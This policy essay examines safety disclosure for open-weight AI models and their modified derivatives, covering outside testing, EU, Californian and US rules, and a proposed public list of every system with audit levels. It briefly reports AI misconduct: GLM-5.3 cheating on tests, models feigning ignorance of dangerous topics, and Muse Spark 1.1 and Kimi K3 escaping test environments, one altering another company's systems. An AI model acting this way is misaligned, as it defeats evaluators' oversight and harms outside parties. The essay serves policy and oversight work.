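Outsiders can't simply read a model's training data from its weights, so some questions are hard to settle. For example, Graphistry suggested that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Similar answers from the models could raise that suspicion, but Z.ai's training records would be much better evidence. Z.ai did not respond to Axios' request for comment.

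The same problem affects safety. If a model does badly on questions about dangerous viruses, the developer may have filtered virology out of the training data, and then the weakness could survive a fair amount of fine-tuning. Or the developer may have included very little biology by accident, or trained the model to pretend that it doesn't know. An outsider can try to tell these apart by tampering with the model, but the developer could immediately say which explanation is right.

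Developers can also have results that nobody else sees. Z.ai's security partners tested GLM-5.3 before the company released the weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that Z.ai published scores on two hacking benchmarks. The public would learn more from the partners' findings, including what they failed to break and what Z.ai changed in response.

Outsiders' scores also need careful reading. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* reports that GLM-5.2 scored 39 per cent on a Semgrep test that involved finding one kind of security flaw, while two set-ups using Anthropic's Claude Code scored 37 and 28 per cent. Semgrep's own product scored 53 to 61 per cent, using software built specifically for the task. The scores therefore reflect the tools around the models as much as the models themselves.

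A model can also get the right answer by cheating. In *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, Pogorelec (2026) reports that the security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 had cheated on some of its tests. Testers who counted only correct answers would have overestimated the model's skill and missed its tendency to break instructions.

### Testing at scale

A round of hacking tests on a large open-weight model might cost less than $1,000 in computing. AISI estimates that one attempt at The Last Ones with GLM-5.2 costs about $46 at Z.ai's advertised prices, compared with about $85 for Claude Opus 4.6. Ten attempts with GLM-5.2 would cost about $460. AISI's short tasks allow up to 875 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes) across all attempts, which would add roughly $400 at the same rate. The actual cost depends on where the tester runs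 the model.

Changing the model takes more resources, because the tester needs the weights on its own machines and must often hold extra data in memory during training. GLM-5.3 Flash has 320 billion weights, slightly more than the Safety Gap Toolkit can handle on a single machine. A serious attempt at malicious fine-tuning also requires specialists and good data.

Even small testing costs add up when there are many derivatives. Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated", which refers to a common technique for removing refusals. At about $860 each, running the hacking tests on all of them would cost nearly $7 million. That is a rough upper figure for computing alone, since many are probably small models that would be cheaper to run. A government could afford it, but it would also need people to check the results, and the tests would cover only one kind of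 risk. People would also upload more models before the testing was finished.

Testing a random sample would reduce the cost and give a fair picture of the typical derivative, but it is bad at finding rare dangerous ones. Suppose a tester samples 300 of the 8,000 models and finds none that gives useful help with a biological weapon. The tester can then be 95 per cent confident only that fewer than about 1 per cent of all the models would give such help. That could still be about 80 models, and an attacker would need to find only one.

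Testers would do better to test the most capable parent models after applying each common method of removing refusals. This would give a fair idea of what most simple copies can do. They could then spend the rest of their time on popular derivatives and on those trained for risky subjects. They would still miss an unusual model that its maker shares privately.

### What hosting platforms can see

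Hugging Face is better placed than most outsiders to find the derivatives that need testing. It holds the files, descriptions and download counts, and it can require people to request permission before downloading. But it can't see what people do with a copy on their own computers.

The 8,000 search results suggest that Hugging Face does not take down a model just because someone has removed its refusals. One reason to allow such models is that researchers use them. Another is that banning the word "abliterated" would mostly lead people to use another word. But since Hugging Face can find these models with a simple search, it could at least tell users what was removed, or link to test results for the parent model.

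Platforms that run models for their users can see the requests, so they could add filters or watch for abuse, much as a developer does with a hosted model. Different hosts may run the same weights with different filters, so a test of the downloaded file doesn't show how safe a particular service is. CAISI warns that its results could differ from those of tests on Z.ai's service or other companies' services, especially on security and safeguards.

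These platforms sometimes make it harder to find a safety report. OpenRouter, which gives access to many companies' models, and other platforms offered a popular model called Ox Alpha before Z.ai confirmed that it was GLM-5.3 Flash. The platforms presumably knew whose model it was, but until the announcement, users could test its answers without knowing which developer's documents to look for.

### What outsiders can and can't replace

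For a prominent open-weight model, outsiders can supply most of the information a developer would report about general ability, hacking skill and refusals. Their results may be more reliable than the developer's, since they can use private tests and have less reason to make the model look good. They could also run a tampering evaluation, but public weights don't guarantee that anyone has done so.

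Outside testers are a poor substitute for developer reporting on biological weapons, because good tests need sensitive material and specialists. Nobody examines the great majority of derivatives. Testing released weights also reveals nothing about stronger models that the developer keeps for internal use.

Only the developer can explain what it put into the training data, what it knew about the model beforehand and why it released it. The Next Web notes that Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2. CAISI and AISI have given readers a good estimate of how well that model can hack, but readers don't know whether any result would have led Z.ai to withhold it.

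## Which laws and government reviews cover open-weight and modified models?

The European Union and California now require developers of the most powerful models to assess and report on serious risks, whether or not they publish the weights. Both require much less from developers of weaker open-weight models, and hardly anyone who modifies a model has to report on the result. In the EU, most of the required safety information goes to regulators, so the public still depends on what developers choose to publish. The US government reviews models before release, but its programme is voluntary and apparently excludes open-weight models.

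### The EU's exemption for open-source models

The EU's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2025. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission has been able to fine developers since 2 August 2026, and models already on the market when the rules began have until 2 August 2027 to comply. OpenAI released gpt-oss three days after the rules began, so the rules applied to it immediately. DeepSeek R1-0528, one of the models OpenAI compared with gpt-oss, was already available, so it has the later deadline.

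The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which are not legally binding, explain how the Commission will apply the rules. As a rough test, a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP), or arithmetic steps, and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Training a model with about a billion weights typically takes about this much computation, so the rules cover some models small enough to run on a phone.

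The developer of a general-purpose model has four main duties:

- keep technical documentation, including evaluation results, and give it to regulators on request
- tell firms that build on the model what it can and can't do
- have a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a summary of the training content

A developer based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Open-source developers are exempt from the first two duties and from appointing a representative.

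To qualify for the exemption, a developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, and the licence must let anyone obtain, use, change and redistribute the model without paying. A licence doesn't qualify if it forbids commercial use or requires companies with very many users to ask for separate permission. Meta has put the second restriction in its Llama licences, so those models probably fall outside the exemption. Qwen models under the Apache 2.0 licence should meet the licence condition. Developers can still forbid particularly dangerous uses, provided the restrictions are proportionate.

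The European Commission justifies the exemption partly by the benefits of open models for research and innovation, and partly by the transparency that public weights already provide. The second reason is weak where safety is concerned, because the exempted documentation includes the results of the developer's own evaluations, which nobody can learn from the weights. The medical software firm in the opening example would also lose its right to information from the original developer, even though it needs to know which tests that developer ran to decide which to repeat.

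### Why the exemption ends at systemic risk

Open-source developers lose the exemption if their model has "systemic risk", which roughly means that it is among the most advanced models and could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a hundred times the general-purpose threshold. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute as having systemic risk.

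The exemption is based largely on the idea that open models are transparent, but transparency doesn't make a dangerous model harmless. Developers of dangerous models must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack, whatever the licence.

A developer can argue that its model is not among the most advanced, but the European Commission won't accept added safeguards as grounds for saying that a model has no systemic risk. This rule is especially sensible for open-weight models, since people who download them can remove the safeguards.

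The computing threshold is less satisfactory. The Commission itself calls training compute an imperfect proxy for what a model can do, and an efficient developer could build a dangerous model with less than 10²⁵ FLOP. The law would still treat that model as having systemic risk if its abilities matched those of the most advanced models. But the developer has to notify the Commission only if the model crosses a computing threshold, so someone else might have to notice it first. The standard for "most advanced" also rises as the best models improve, so a model could fall below it while remaining just as dangerous. The voluntary commitments made in Seoul have the same problem.

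### What the Code of Practice adds

Developers can use a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, to show that they comply with the Act. The code's safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) applies only to models with systemic risk. Signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Meta declined to sign in July 2025. A company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it meets the same legal duties.

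Signatories send a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, by the time they put a model on the market. They can send it up to 15 business days late if the AI Office believes they are acting in good faith and they provide an interim report. The full report includes:

- the versions on the market or in use, and how their risks and safeguards differ
- all evaluation results relevant to systemic risk, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation
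- a comparison of the risk with safeguards in place and the risk when testers draw out the model's full abilities
- the reasons for accepting the remaining risk, and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold
- how the company uses the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models

These requirements would fill several of the gaps in voluntary safety reports. For example, OpenAI would have to describe GPT-5.4 Pro as well as GPT-5.4 Thinking. Signatories must also update a model's report if its abilities change materially, including through further training, new tools or more computing power when it answers. If the change is deliberate, they must finish the update before releasing the new version. They must generally update the reports on their most capable models every six months, even without a known problem.

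Under the Code, the lack of an agreed way to measure a risk is also little excuse for omitting it. Signatories can describe a risk in words, such as "moderate", if they can't give a number, and they must explain their uncertainties and assumptions.

The public is entitled to much less information than the AI Office. Under the Code (Samwald et al.), signatories need to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken their safeguards. They don't have to publish a summary at all for a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, a "safe reference model", and they make the case themselves that both models meet the Code's criteria. A company could therefore give the AI Office a thorough account of an open-weight model but give its users, such as hospitals, only a page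 of general description or nothing at all.

The Code requires safeguards to withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, taking into account how the developer releases the model. Developers who publish weights would find this hard to show without a tampering evaluation. The Code suggests withholding the weights at first as one possible safeguard. It also requires signatories to withdraw or recall a model where necessary if its risk becomes unacceptable, but open-weight developers can't do this for copies that people have already downloaded.

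The Act only partly covers internal deployment. Its definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. But the European Commission treats a model as on the market if a company uses it internally for a process that is essential to a product or service, or that affects people's rights. A regulator might consider a model that writes training code essential to a company's chatbot, even if the company calls it a research tool. The Code requires lighter evaluations throughout development, but the full Model Report is due only when the model goes on the market.

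### When someone who modifies a model becomes responsible

If a developer modifies its own model, including by merging, quantisation or distillation, the European Commission generally regards the result as the same model. The developer must therefore update any required documentation as it makes new versions.

Other people who modify the model become responsible for it only if they significantly change its generality, abilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. A customer who uses a developer's fine-tuning service may not count as the modifier, because the developer still controls the weights.

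Suppose a developer trains an open-weight model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens of text. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six FLOP per weight per token, or 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for this model. Anyone who modifies the model would become responsible for the modified version only if they used more than a third of that compute, or 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Training | Tokens | Computing used (FLOP) | Share of original | Responsible under the test? |
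|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original model | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 100% | Yes, the original developer |
| Fine-tuning to remove refusals | 15 million | 6.3 × 10¹⁸ | 0.0001% | No |
| Extensive further training on medical text | 6 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 40% | Yes, the medical company |

The fine-tuning in the second row could consist of 10,000 examples of 500 tokens each, repeated three times. Reaching the threshold would take more than 300,000 times as much computing. Because the number of weights stays the same, someone would effectively have to train the model on a third as much text as its original developer did. Removing refusals takes far less, because the training only has to stop the model from withholding dangerous knowledge it already has. Quantising or merging models without further training uses almost no computing and would also stay below the threshold.

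The medical company in the third row would have to document its changes and the new training data, but not the original model. If it released the result as open source, it could use the exemption too. The two training runs together stay below 10²⁵ FLOP. If the original had been a model with systemic risk, the medical company would have taken on the heavier duties and had to notify the Commission.

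If the person modifying a model can't find out or estimate how much computing the original took, the threshold becomes a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for other models. In the example, the threshold for other models would be about 63 times lower than the usual one, but still more than 5,000 times the computing needed to remove the refusals.

The European Commission has a reasonable argument for setting the threshold high, since a lower one would require thousands of small firms and hobbyists to document minor changes. It expects most fine-tuning to fall outside the rules. It also argues that the original developer can't reasonably foresee how a very large modification would change the risk. This implies that the developer can foresee the effects of smaller modifications and should include them in its own assessment.

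That division of responsibility works fairly well for models with systemic risk, whose developers must plan for fine-tuning attacks. It leaves a gap for models below 10²⁵ FLOP, because the open-source developer doesn't have to test for tampering and the person who removes the safeguards doesn't have to report it. The Commission could apply the guidelines more strictly by arguing that a small but dangerous fine-tune meets the underlying test, since the one-third figure is only indicative and the test includes a significant change in systemic risk. Little in the Commission's published explanations suggests that it intends to do so.

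### Rules for products and the first enforcement

Other parts of the AI Act apply to finished products, regardless of how much computing power someone used to modify the underlying model. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) lists medical devices among the products subject to the Act's full rules for high-risk systems. If the hospital software in the opening example served as a safety component of such a device, those rules would apply to it, but only from 2 August 2028, because the EU postponed them in July 2026. The postponement left the Act's core requirements unchanged, according to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*.

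A new ban took effect sooner, on 2 December 2026. Companies may not put an AI system on the EU market if its purpose is to create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. They must also take reasonable safety measures to prevent a system from creating such material. The ban covers one of the worst uses of modified image models, but it will be difficult to enforce against anonymous uploaders. As a prohibition, it also won't produce safety reports on other modified models.

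The European Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that one set covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training content. If a company's answers are inadequate, the AI Office can run its own evaluation of the model. The requests show that the Commission has begun checking, which no one does for most voluntary safety reports, but they don't establish that any company broke the law.

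### California and New York

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, sets a much higher compute threshold than the EU does. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, about 16 times the compute used to train the 70-billion-weight model in the example. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers whose annual revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeds $500 million.

These large developers must publish a safety framework. When they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one, they must also publish a report that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators. Smaller developers above the computing threshold publish a more basic report. A developer can remove sensitive details from these documents but must say what kind of information it removed and why.

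SB 53 has no exemption for open weights. It counts making a model available for others to copy or modify as releasing it, so a developer can't avoid reporting by offering a download instead of a service. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can already get in similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer can't rely on this exclusion just because a competitor's model gives the same dangerous answer, which limits the usual marginal-risk argument.

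Most modified models aren't covered, because a company that fine-tunes someone else's model is covered only if its own computing reaches the threshold, which no ordinary fine-tune would. The law addresses internal deployment more than most voluntary safety reports do. Large developers must explain in their frameworks how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally, and must regularly send summaries of their assessments to the state. Those summaries, unlike the frameworks, are not necessarily public.

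New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. But developers will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours, while California usually allows 15 days.

### China's rules and recommendations

China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI apply to both open and closed models. *Beyond the Binary* finds that they mainly concern content control, intellectual property and users' rights, and give less attention to issues specific to advanced AI, such as testing for unexpected behaviour. The measures regulate services offered to the public in mainland China, so a company that offers a modified model to the public there can fall under them, while one that uses a model only internally does not.

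TC260, the standards committee behind China's AI Safety Governance Framework, has made recommendations for open-source AI. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, the committee wants developers and open-source communities to work together more closely on rules for disclosing risks, define prohibited uses clearly, and settle who is responsible for security. This could help with derivatives, because the communities that share models can see many versions that the original developer can't. These are only recommendations, though. DeepSeek's three-tier release policy is more specific about when to withhold weights, but the company can change it.

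### The US government's voluntary review

The Trump administration has a voluntary programme for reviewing the safety of advanced models before release. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, August 2026) described the programme as secretive and said it apparently excluded open-weight models. MacCarthy attributes the exclusion partly to a campaign led by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association, which were responding to suggestions from some officials that the government might restrict Chinese open models. He agrees that banning open models in general would be a terrible idea, but thinks they should still undergo safety reviews.

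MacCarthy's main argument is that a model's ordinary risks don't depend on whether its developer later publishes the weights. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy sees no sense in reviewing the first model but exempting the second because of a business decision to publish its weights. Open models can misbehave too. Researchers reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had escaped its test environment, though it didn't break into anyone else's systems.

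One objection to reviewing an open model's safeguards is that users can remove them in minutes. MacCarthy replies that people can also remove a closed model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, or get around them through distillation. This is true but understates the difference, because a closed model's developer can inspect fine-tuning data and cut off a customer. A better answer would be to review open models with their safeguards already removed, so that the government could judge whether the underlying abilities were acceptable before anyone published the weights.

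A stronger objection is that the government could do little about a bad result. Once a foreign developer publishes weights, copies spread worldwide, and an American ban would mainly affect law-abiding companies and researchers, including defenders like the Hugging Face staff who needed an open-weight model to investigate the July attack. MacCarthy responds that most people get models from platforms such as Hugging Face or run them on large cloud services, which American law can reach. He argues that a ban would make dangerous models harder to find, as bans do with other illegal material. He also thinks the United States and China could cooperate on narrow risks such as biological weapons, and that requiring a review for access to the American market would give the United States more influence in those talks.

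These replies are convincing for very large models, which few people can run without a cloud service, but much less so for a model that fits on an ordinary computer, because a determined attacker needs only one copy. However, the objection is about banning models that are already public, so it doesn't justify exempting an American company that has not yet published its weights, when the government can still influence whether it does. A review could also be useful without a ban, because defenders can use its findings, as they could with the British and American tests of Kimi K3.

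### Coverage by regime

The table compares the main rules as of December 2026.

| Regime | Open-weight models | Versions modified by others | Internal deployment | Who gets the safety information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, open-source models without systemic risk | Exempt from technical documentation | Usually not covered below a third of the original computing | Covered only if it counts as being on the market | The developer decides |
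| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Covered | Same threshold, but heavier duties above it | Partly covered | The AI Office, with a public summary in some cases |
| California's SB 53 | Covered above 10²⁶ FLOP | Covered only if the modifier's own computing reaches the threshold | Covered for large developers | The public for releases, the state for internal risk assessments |
| China's interim measures | Covered when offered as a public service | Covered when offered as a public service | Not covered | Regulators, for some services |
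| US voluntary review | Apparently excluded | Not publicly known | Not publicly known | Not publicly known |

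## What disclosure practice would cover the missing systems?

A developer could publish a list of every system it runs or releases, give the assessment status of each, and explain why any haven't been assessed. Published proposals already contain most of what the list would need, including rules for when to retest and a template that people who modify a model could use. Outsiders could check much of the list, but only a deep audit could show that it is complete.

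### A list of every system

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn auditors about "portfolio blindness", or examining a company's most visible or best-behaved system and missing a riskier one. A company may also have research models, preview builds for partners, versions fine-tuned for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. Even an accurate good result for the flagship model can mislead readers who assume it is typical of the company's systems.

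One inference from this warning is that there should be a public list of every model, version and deployment. Each entry would give the system's name and version, how people access it and when they began using it. The same weights could appear in several entries because a system's instructions, filters and tools can change its risk even when the weights stay the same, as Brundage and colleagues point out.

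The list also needs a limit. A developer may save hundreds of intermediate versions during one training run, and listing them all would make the important entries hard to find. A workable rule is to list a system once customers, partners or the company's own staff use it for real work. This includes previews, unannounced updates and internal models, but leaves out discarded experiments.

### A status for each entry

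Each system on the list would have one of four statuses:

- **Assessed.** The developer tested this version as people use it, and links to the results.
- **Covered by another report.** The developer names the report and explains why its results apply.
- **Assessed provisionally.** The developer used a method that others have not agreed on.
- **Not assessed.** The developer gives the reason and a date for reviewing it.

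The second and fourth resemble the codes "included elsewhere" and "not estimated" in greenhouse gas inventories. The safety card template that Chae and colleagues propose for open-weight models also has a space for anything the developer did not evaluate and another for the date of the next review. That date applies to the whole card, so a developer could review the card on time and still ignore a missing assessment. A separate date for each missing assessment would be better.

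"Covered by another report" is the easiest status to abuse. OpenAI's reason for not reporting on o3-pro separately, that it shared a model with o3, would not be enough. The developer would also need to give evidence, such as biology scores that stayed below the danger threshold when the model was allowed as many attempts as the paid version makes.

### The method, its assumptions and its uncertainty

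*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a short standard summary of test results. An EvalCard lists the languages and the kinds of input and output that the developer tested, followed by the results on abilities and safety. For each result, the developer states what the test is supposed to measure, how it calculated the score and how it prompted the model. The format doesn't require a fixed set of tests, so developers report whichever ones they ran.

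Dhar and colleagues would put the card wherever people get the model, such as its download page or the developer's dashboard, so that it is hard to miss. They also want at least one result from prompts without worked examples, because differences in prompting make scores hard to compare.

They tried to fill in cards for three existing models, including OLMo 2, an unusually open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Even for OLMo 2, they often had to look up the scoring method in other papers, and only three of the nine ability tests on its finished card have a result without worked examples. The developer had reported safety as a single average of 80.6 across six datasets. That average could come from six scores of about 80 or, much more worryingly, from five of about 97 and one of zero.

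EvalCards would make results easier to find and compare, but they can't reveal a system that has no card. Many boxes on the OLMo 2 card contain only "N.A.", so readers can't tell whether the developer skipped the test or didn't publish the result. The format also has no standard field for the attacker the developer assumed, or for whether the safeguards were on. Dhar and colleagues have not yet tested whether users find the cards helpful.

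An entry for an open-weight model needs more detail. Chae and colleagues' template has spaces for the number of test prompts, the judge, the date and the effort it took to get past the safeguards. A developer could add the attacker's assumed skill and budget, and a range for the result. For example, the entry might report that two engineers removed the model's refusals in a day for $500, that the altered model then complied with 85 to 95 per cent of harmful requests, and that a better-funded team might also have taught it new skills.

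### Changes that require a new test

Test results go out of date when the system changes. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* names five kinds of change after which developers should retest the affected parts of a model. The table lists them with invented examples, and its last column is an inference about which tests matter most.

| Change | Example | Tests to repeat first |
|---|---|---|
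| Training data | The developer adds a large collection of virology papers | Biological knowledge |
| Later training methods | The developer starts rewarding answers that users like | Refusals and sycophancy |
| Architecture | The developer redesigns the model so that it can handle much longer documents | All the main tests, since the effects are hard to predict |
| Tools and independent action | The model can now browse the web and run code | Hacking and agent hijacking |
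| Release mode | The developer publishes the weights of a hosted model | Tests without safeguards, and tampering evaluations |

Brundage and colleagues would add serious incidents to this list. They recommend timing checks according to how quickly things change, with a deep review of company procedures once or twice a year, a new review after each major release, and automatic monitoring of settings that can change daily. Auditors would also state the conditions under which a finding holds, and the finding would lapse if any of those conditions stopped being met.

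The same rule would work well for the list. If a developer tested its model without web access and marked it "assessed", the status would change to "not assessed" on the day the developer switched on web access, and stay that way until the developer repeated the relevant tests. Under this rule, OpenAI's faulty GPT-4o update would have needed a new entry stating which tests the company had repeated.

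The developer still has to decide which changes are big enough to count. Publishing its criteria in advance would leave it less room to decide in its own favor. It also needs a review date for open-weight models it never changes, because attackers' tools improve.

### A short record for derivatives

Chae and colleagues' template lets people who modify a model build on the original developer's safety card. Someone who fine-tunes a model can refer to that card but shouldn't copy it word for word, because its claims may no longer be true. They should state what they changed and which parts of the card still apply. Even after a minor change, they should at least spot-check the most important safety scenarios.

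The full template has nine sections and dozens of boxes, which is far too much for most people who upload a modified model. A shorter record could keep only the essentials. The medical software firm from the opening example might publish this one, in which all the details are invented:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Base model | Name, exact version and a link to the original safety report |
| Change | Fine-tuned on 40,000 clinical notes |
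| Other models used | A hosted model wrote 5,000 of the practice answers |
| Tests repeated | 300 harmful requests to the original and the product, with the same settings and judge; the original complied with 12 and the product with 27 |
| Not tested | Languages other than English |
| Next review | 1 June 2027, or sooner if the base model or training data changes |

The hospital can see that compliance with harmful requests rose from 4 to 9 per cent, and can ask the firm how it plans to respond. The hospital could not have learned of this increase from the original developer's report.

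A hobbyist who uploads an experiment could fill in only the first two fields and write "none" under tests. This would take a minute and still help others trace the model. Chae and colleagues suggest that hosting platforms could eventually copy information about a model's origins automatically when someone uploads a modified version.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer has six systems and publishes its first list on 1 January 2027. It measures use by the number of tokens each system processes in a month. It knows this figure for the systems on its own servers but has to guess for the two that people download.

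| System | Status | Reason or method | Next review | Monthly use (billions of tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | Assessed | Tested with and without safeguards | 1 July 2027 | 600 |
| Stronger paid version | Covered by the hosted model's report | Same weights, and the main risk tests allowed as many attempts as this version makes | 1 July 2027 | 50 |
| Open-weight version | Assessed provisionally | Tested after the developer removed its refusals and fine-tuned it on biology | 1 July 2027 | 200 (estimate) |
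| Compressed copy | Not assessed | The developer has not yet repeated the refusal tests | 1 March 2027 | 100 (estimate) |
| Fine-tuning service | Not assessed | Customers' versions differ, and the developer has no sampling plan | 1 April 2027 | 20 |
| Internal model | Not assessed | Staff began using it in December, before testing finished | 31 January 2027 | 30 |

The developer can calculate its coverage by counting systems or by adding up their use. Both figures depend on which statuses count as covered.

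| Statuses that count | Share of systems | Share of use |
|---|---|---|
| Assessed | 1 of 6 (17%) | 600 of 1,000 (60%) |
| Assessed, or covered by another report | 2 of 6 (33%) | 650 of 1,000 (65%) |
| Assessed, covered by another report, or assessed provisionally | 3 of 6 (50%) | 850 of 1,000 (85%) |

The three systems the developer has not assessed make up half the list but only 15 per cent of use, because most people use the hosted model, which the developer tested most thoroughly.

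Neither figure measures risk. Testing the compressed copy next would raise coverage by use from 85 to 95 per cent, while testing the internal model would raise it only to 88 per cent. So a developer that wanted a better score would test the compressed copy first, even if the internal model was its most capable system and helped to write the code for the next model.

Counting systems has a different weakness, because the result depends on how the developer divides the list. If the developer offered the compressed copy in four sizes and listed each separately, the list would grow to nine systems and coverage would fall from 50 to 33 per cent. Testing those four nearly identical files would then raise coverage to 78 per cent. The whole fine-tuning service counts as one system, although it may contain thousands of different models.

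Coverage by use also depends on the developer's guess about how much people use the downloaded models. If actual use were a third of that guess, coverage would be 90 per cent, and if it were three times the guess, coverage would be 78 per cent. Without the provisional assessment, the range would be 41 to 81 per cent. The developer should publish both measures with this range, but readers will learn more from the list itself.

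### What an audit would add

A developer could leave a system off its list or describe a test that it never ran. Brundage and colleagues propose that independent auditors check frontier developers' safety and security claims using information that the public can't see. They define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence to place in an audit's conclusions. The last column applies their descriptions of these levels to the list.

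| Level | Typical length | Rough cost | What auditors could check on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Whether the claims about one system look sound |
| AAL-2 | Several months or more | $1 million or more | Whether the models tested are the ones in use, and whether a sample of results holds up |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Whether any major system is missing |
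| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Whether the company is deliberately hiding even fairly small systems |

Brundage and colleagues recommend that all frontier AI meet at least AAL-1, and that the most advanced developers aim to reach AAL-2 soon. In January 2026, they considered AAL-3 at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. Auditors at the first two levels could miss a system that the company had not disclosed. This seriously limits the audits available soonest, which could check the systems a company lists but not establish that the list is complete.

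At the higher levels, auditors would look for missing systems partly by tracking how much computing power the company uses. If the listed systems and known experiments accounted for only 70 per cent of that use, the auditors could ask about the remaining 30 per cent.

Audits would add less for open-weight models. Brundage and colleagues focus on closed models and say only part of their proposal is relevant to open ones. They also don't treat a company as a model's developer just because it hosts the service customers use to fine-tune it. But they mention versions fine-tuned for customers in their warning about portfolio blindness, so auditors of the hosting company should at least ask how it screens and samples those versions.

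### Cost to small developers

A small company should be able to follow this practice even if it can't afford the tests. With three models, it probably needs only an afternoon to write the list. For any test it has no budget to run, it can enter "not assessed" and give that reason.

*The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to decide how much testing is reasonable. It applies the EU law principle of proportionality, which limits what regulators can demand. Under this principle, regulators may require a test only if it provides useful information about the risk, no less burdensome test would work as well, and the burden does not clearly outweigh the benefit.

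One proposal is for developers to start with cheap tests and move to expensive ones only if the results are unclear or worrying. It gives the example of three tests of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. HonestCyberEval is cheap and shows the model the code that contains the flaws. BountyBench is closer to the work of security experts but takes more effort to set up. CyberGym covers the most flaws and appears to be the most expensive. A model that clearly fails HonestCyberEval is unlikely to succeed in real conditions, so the developer may be able to stop there. Passing it is only weak evidence of danger, but it is a good reason to run a harder test.

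An open-weight model can fail the cheap test just by refusing to answer, as gpt-oss did, so the developer should run the test on a version without refusals.

Mougan and colleagues would also judge the burden of testing in light of the company's size, how it releases the model, and how far the company created its own constraints. A small company could justify doing less for a model with a few hundred users than for an open-weight model that millions of people download. Similarly, under the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, simplified evaluation is enough for models well below the frontier. But Mougan and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have no settled way to weigh a test's burden against its value.

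### Hazardous details and trade secrets

A developer can fill in the list without publishing dangerous test results. It can mark a system as assessed, state whether the system crossed a threshold, and describe the kind of detail it withheld. California already expects large developers to explain their redactions in roughly this way.

Still, the list could show attackers where to look, since "not assessed" next to the fine-tuning service might suggest that its protections are weak. This is a fair concern, but attackers can already test public systems themselves. If the developer knows of a weakness it has not yet fixed, it could tell auditors or regulators immediately and publish the details after a fixed delay. Security researchers often handle software flaws similarly.

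Trade secrets matter most for internal models, because competitors could learn from an entry that a new model exists. The developer could use a neutral label, such as "internal model A", and state only whether the model is more capable than the public ones. Usage figures may also be sensitive, but a range such as "1 to 10 per cent" would be enough for a rough coverage calculation.

Auditors would need confidential details, and Brundage and colleagues point out that other industries already have ways to share such information. Companies considering a merger, for example, let a separate team examine confidential information and keep that team out of decisions where its knowledge could create a conflict of interest. Auditors of AI companies could work on monitored computers or at the company's offices. Newer technology lets an auditor test a model without seeing its weights or revealing the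 tests to the company. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried one such system, but only with small models that were not in commercial use.

### Lists filled in without care

Many risk sections in Hugging Face model cards are blank or contain only automatic text, and developers could fill in a new disclosure list the same way. Chae and colleagues acknowledge that developers have an incentive to present their models favourably, and that disclosures such as privacy notices often fail to inform consumers. They reply that people who build on models are more technically skilled than ordinary consumers, which is true of many software firms but less so of the hospitals that buy from them. They also recommend avoiding long lists of questions, but their own template follows this advice poorly.

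A few rules would make careless entries easier to spot. The developer would have to choose one of the four statuses instead of writing a vague paragraph. Whenever it chose "not assessed", it would have to give a reason and a deadline. In the worked example, if 1 March 2027 passed without a result for the compressed copy, anyone could see that the developer had missed its deadline. The developer would also have to keep old versions of the list online, so that readers could see if it had repeatedly postponed the same test.

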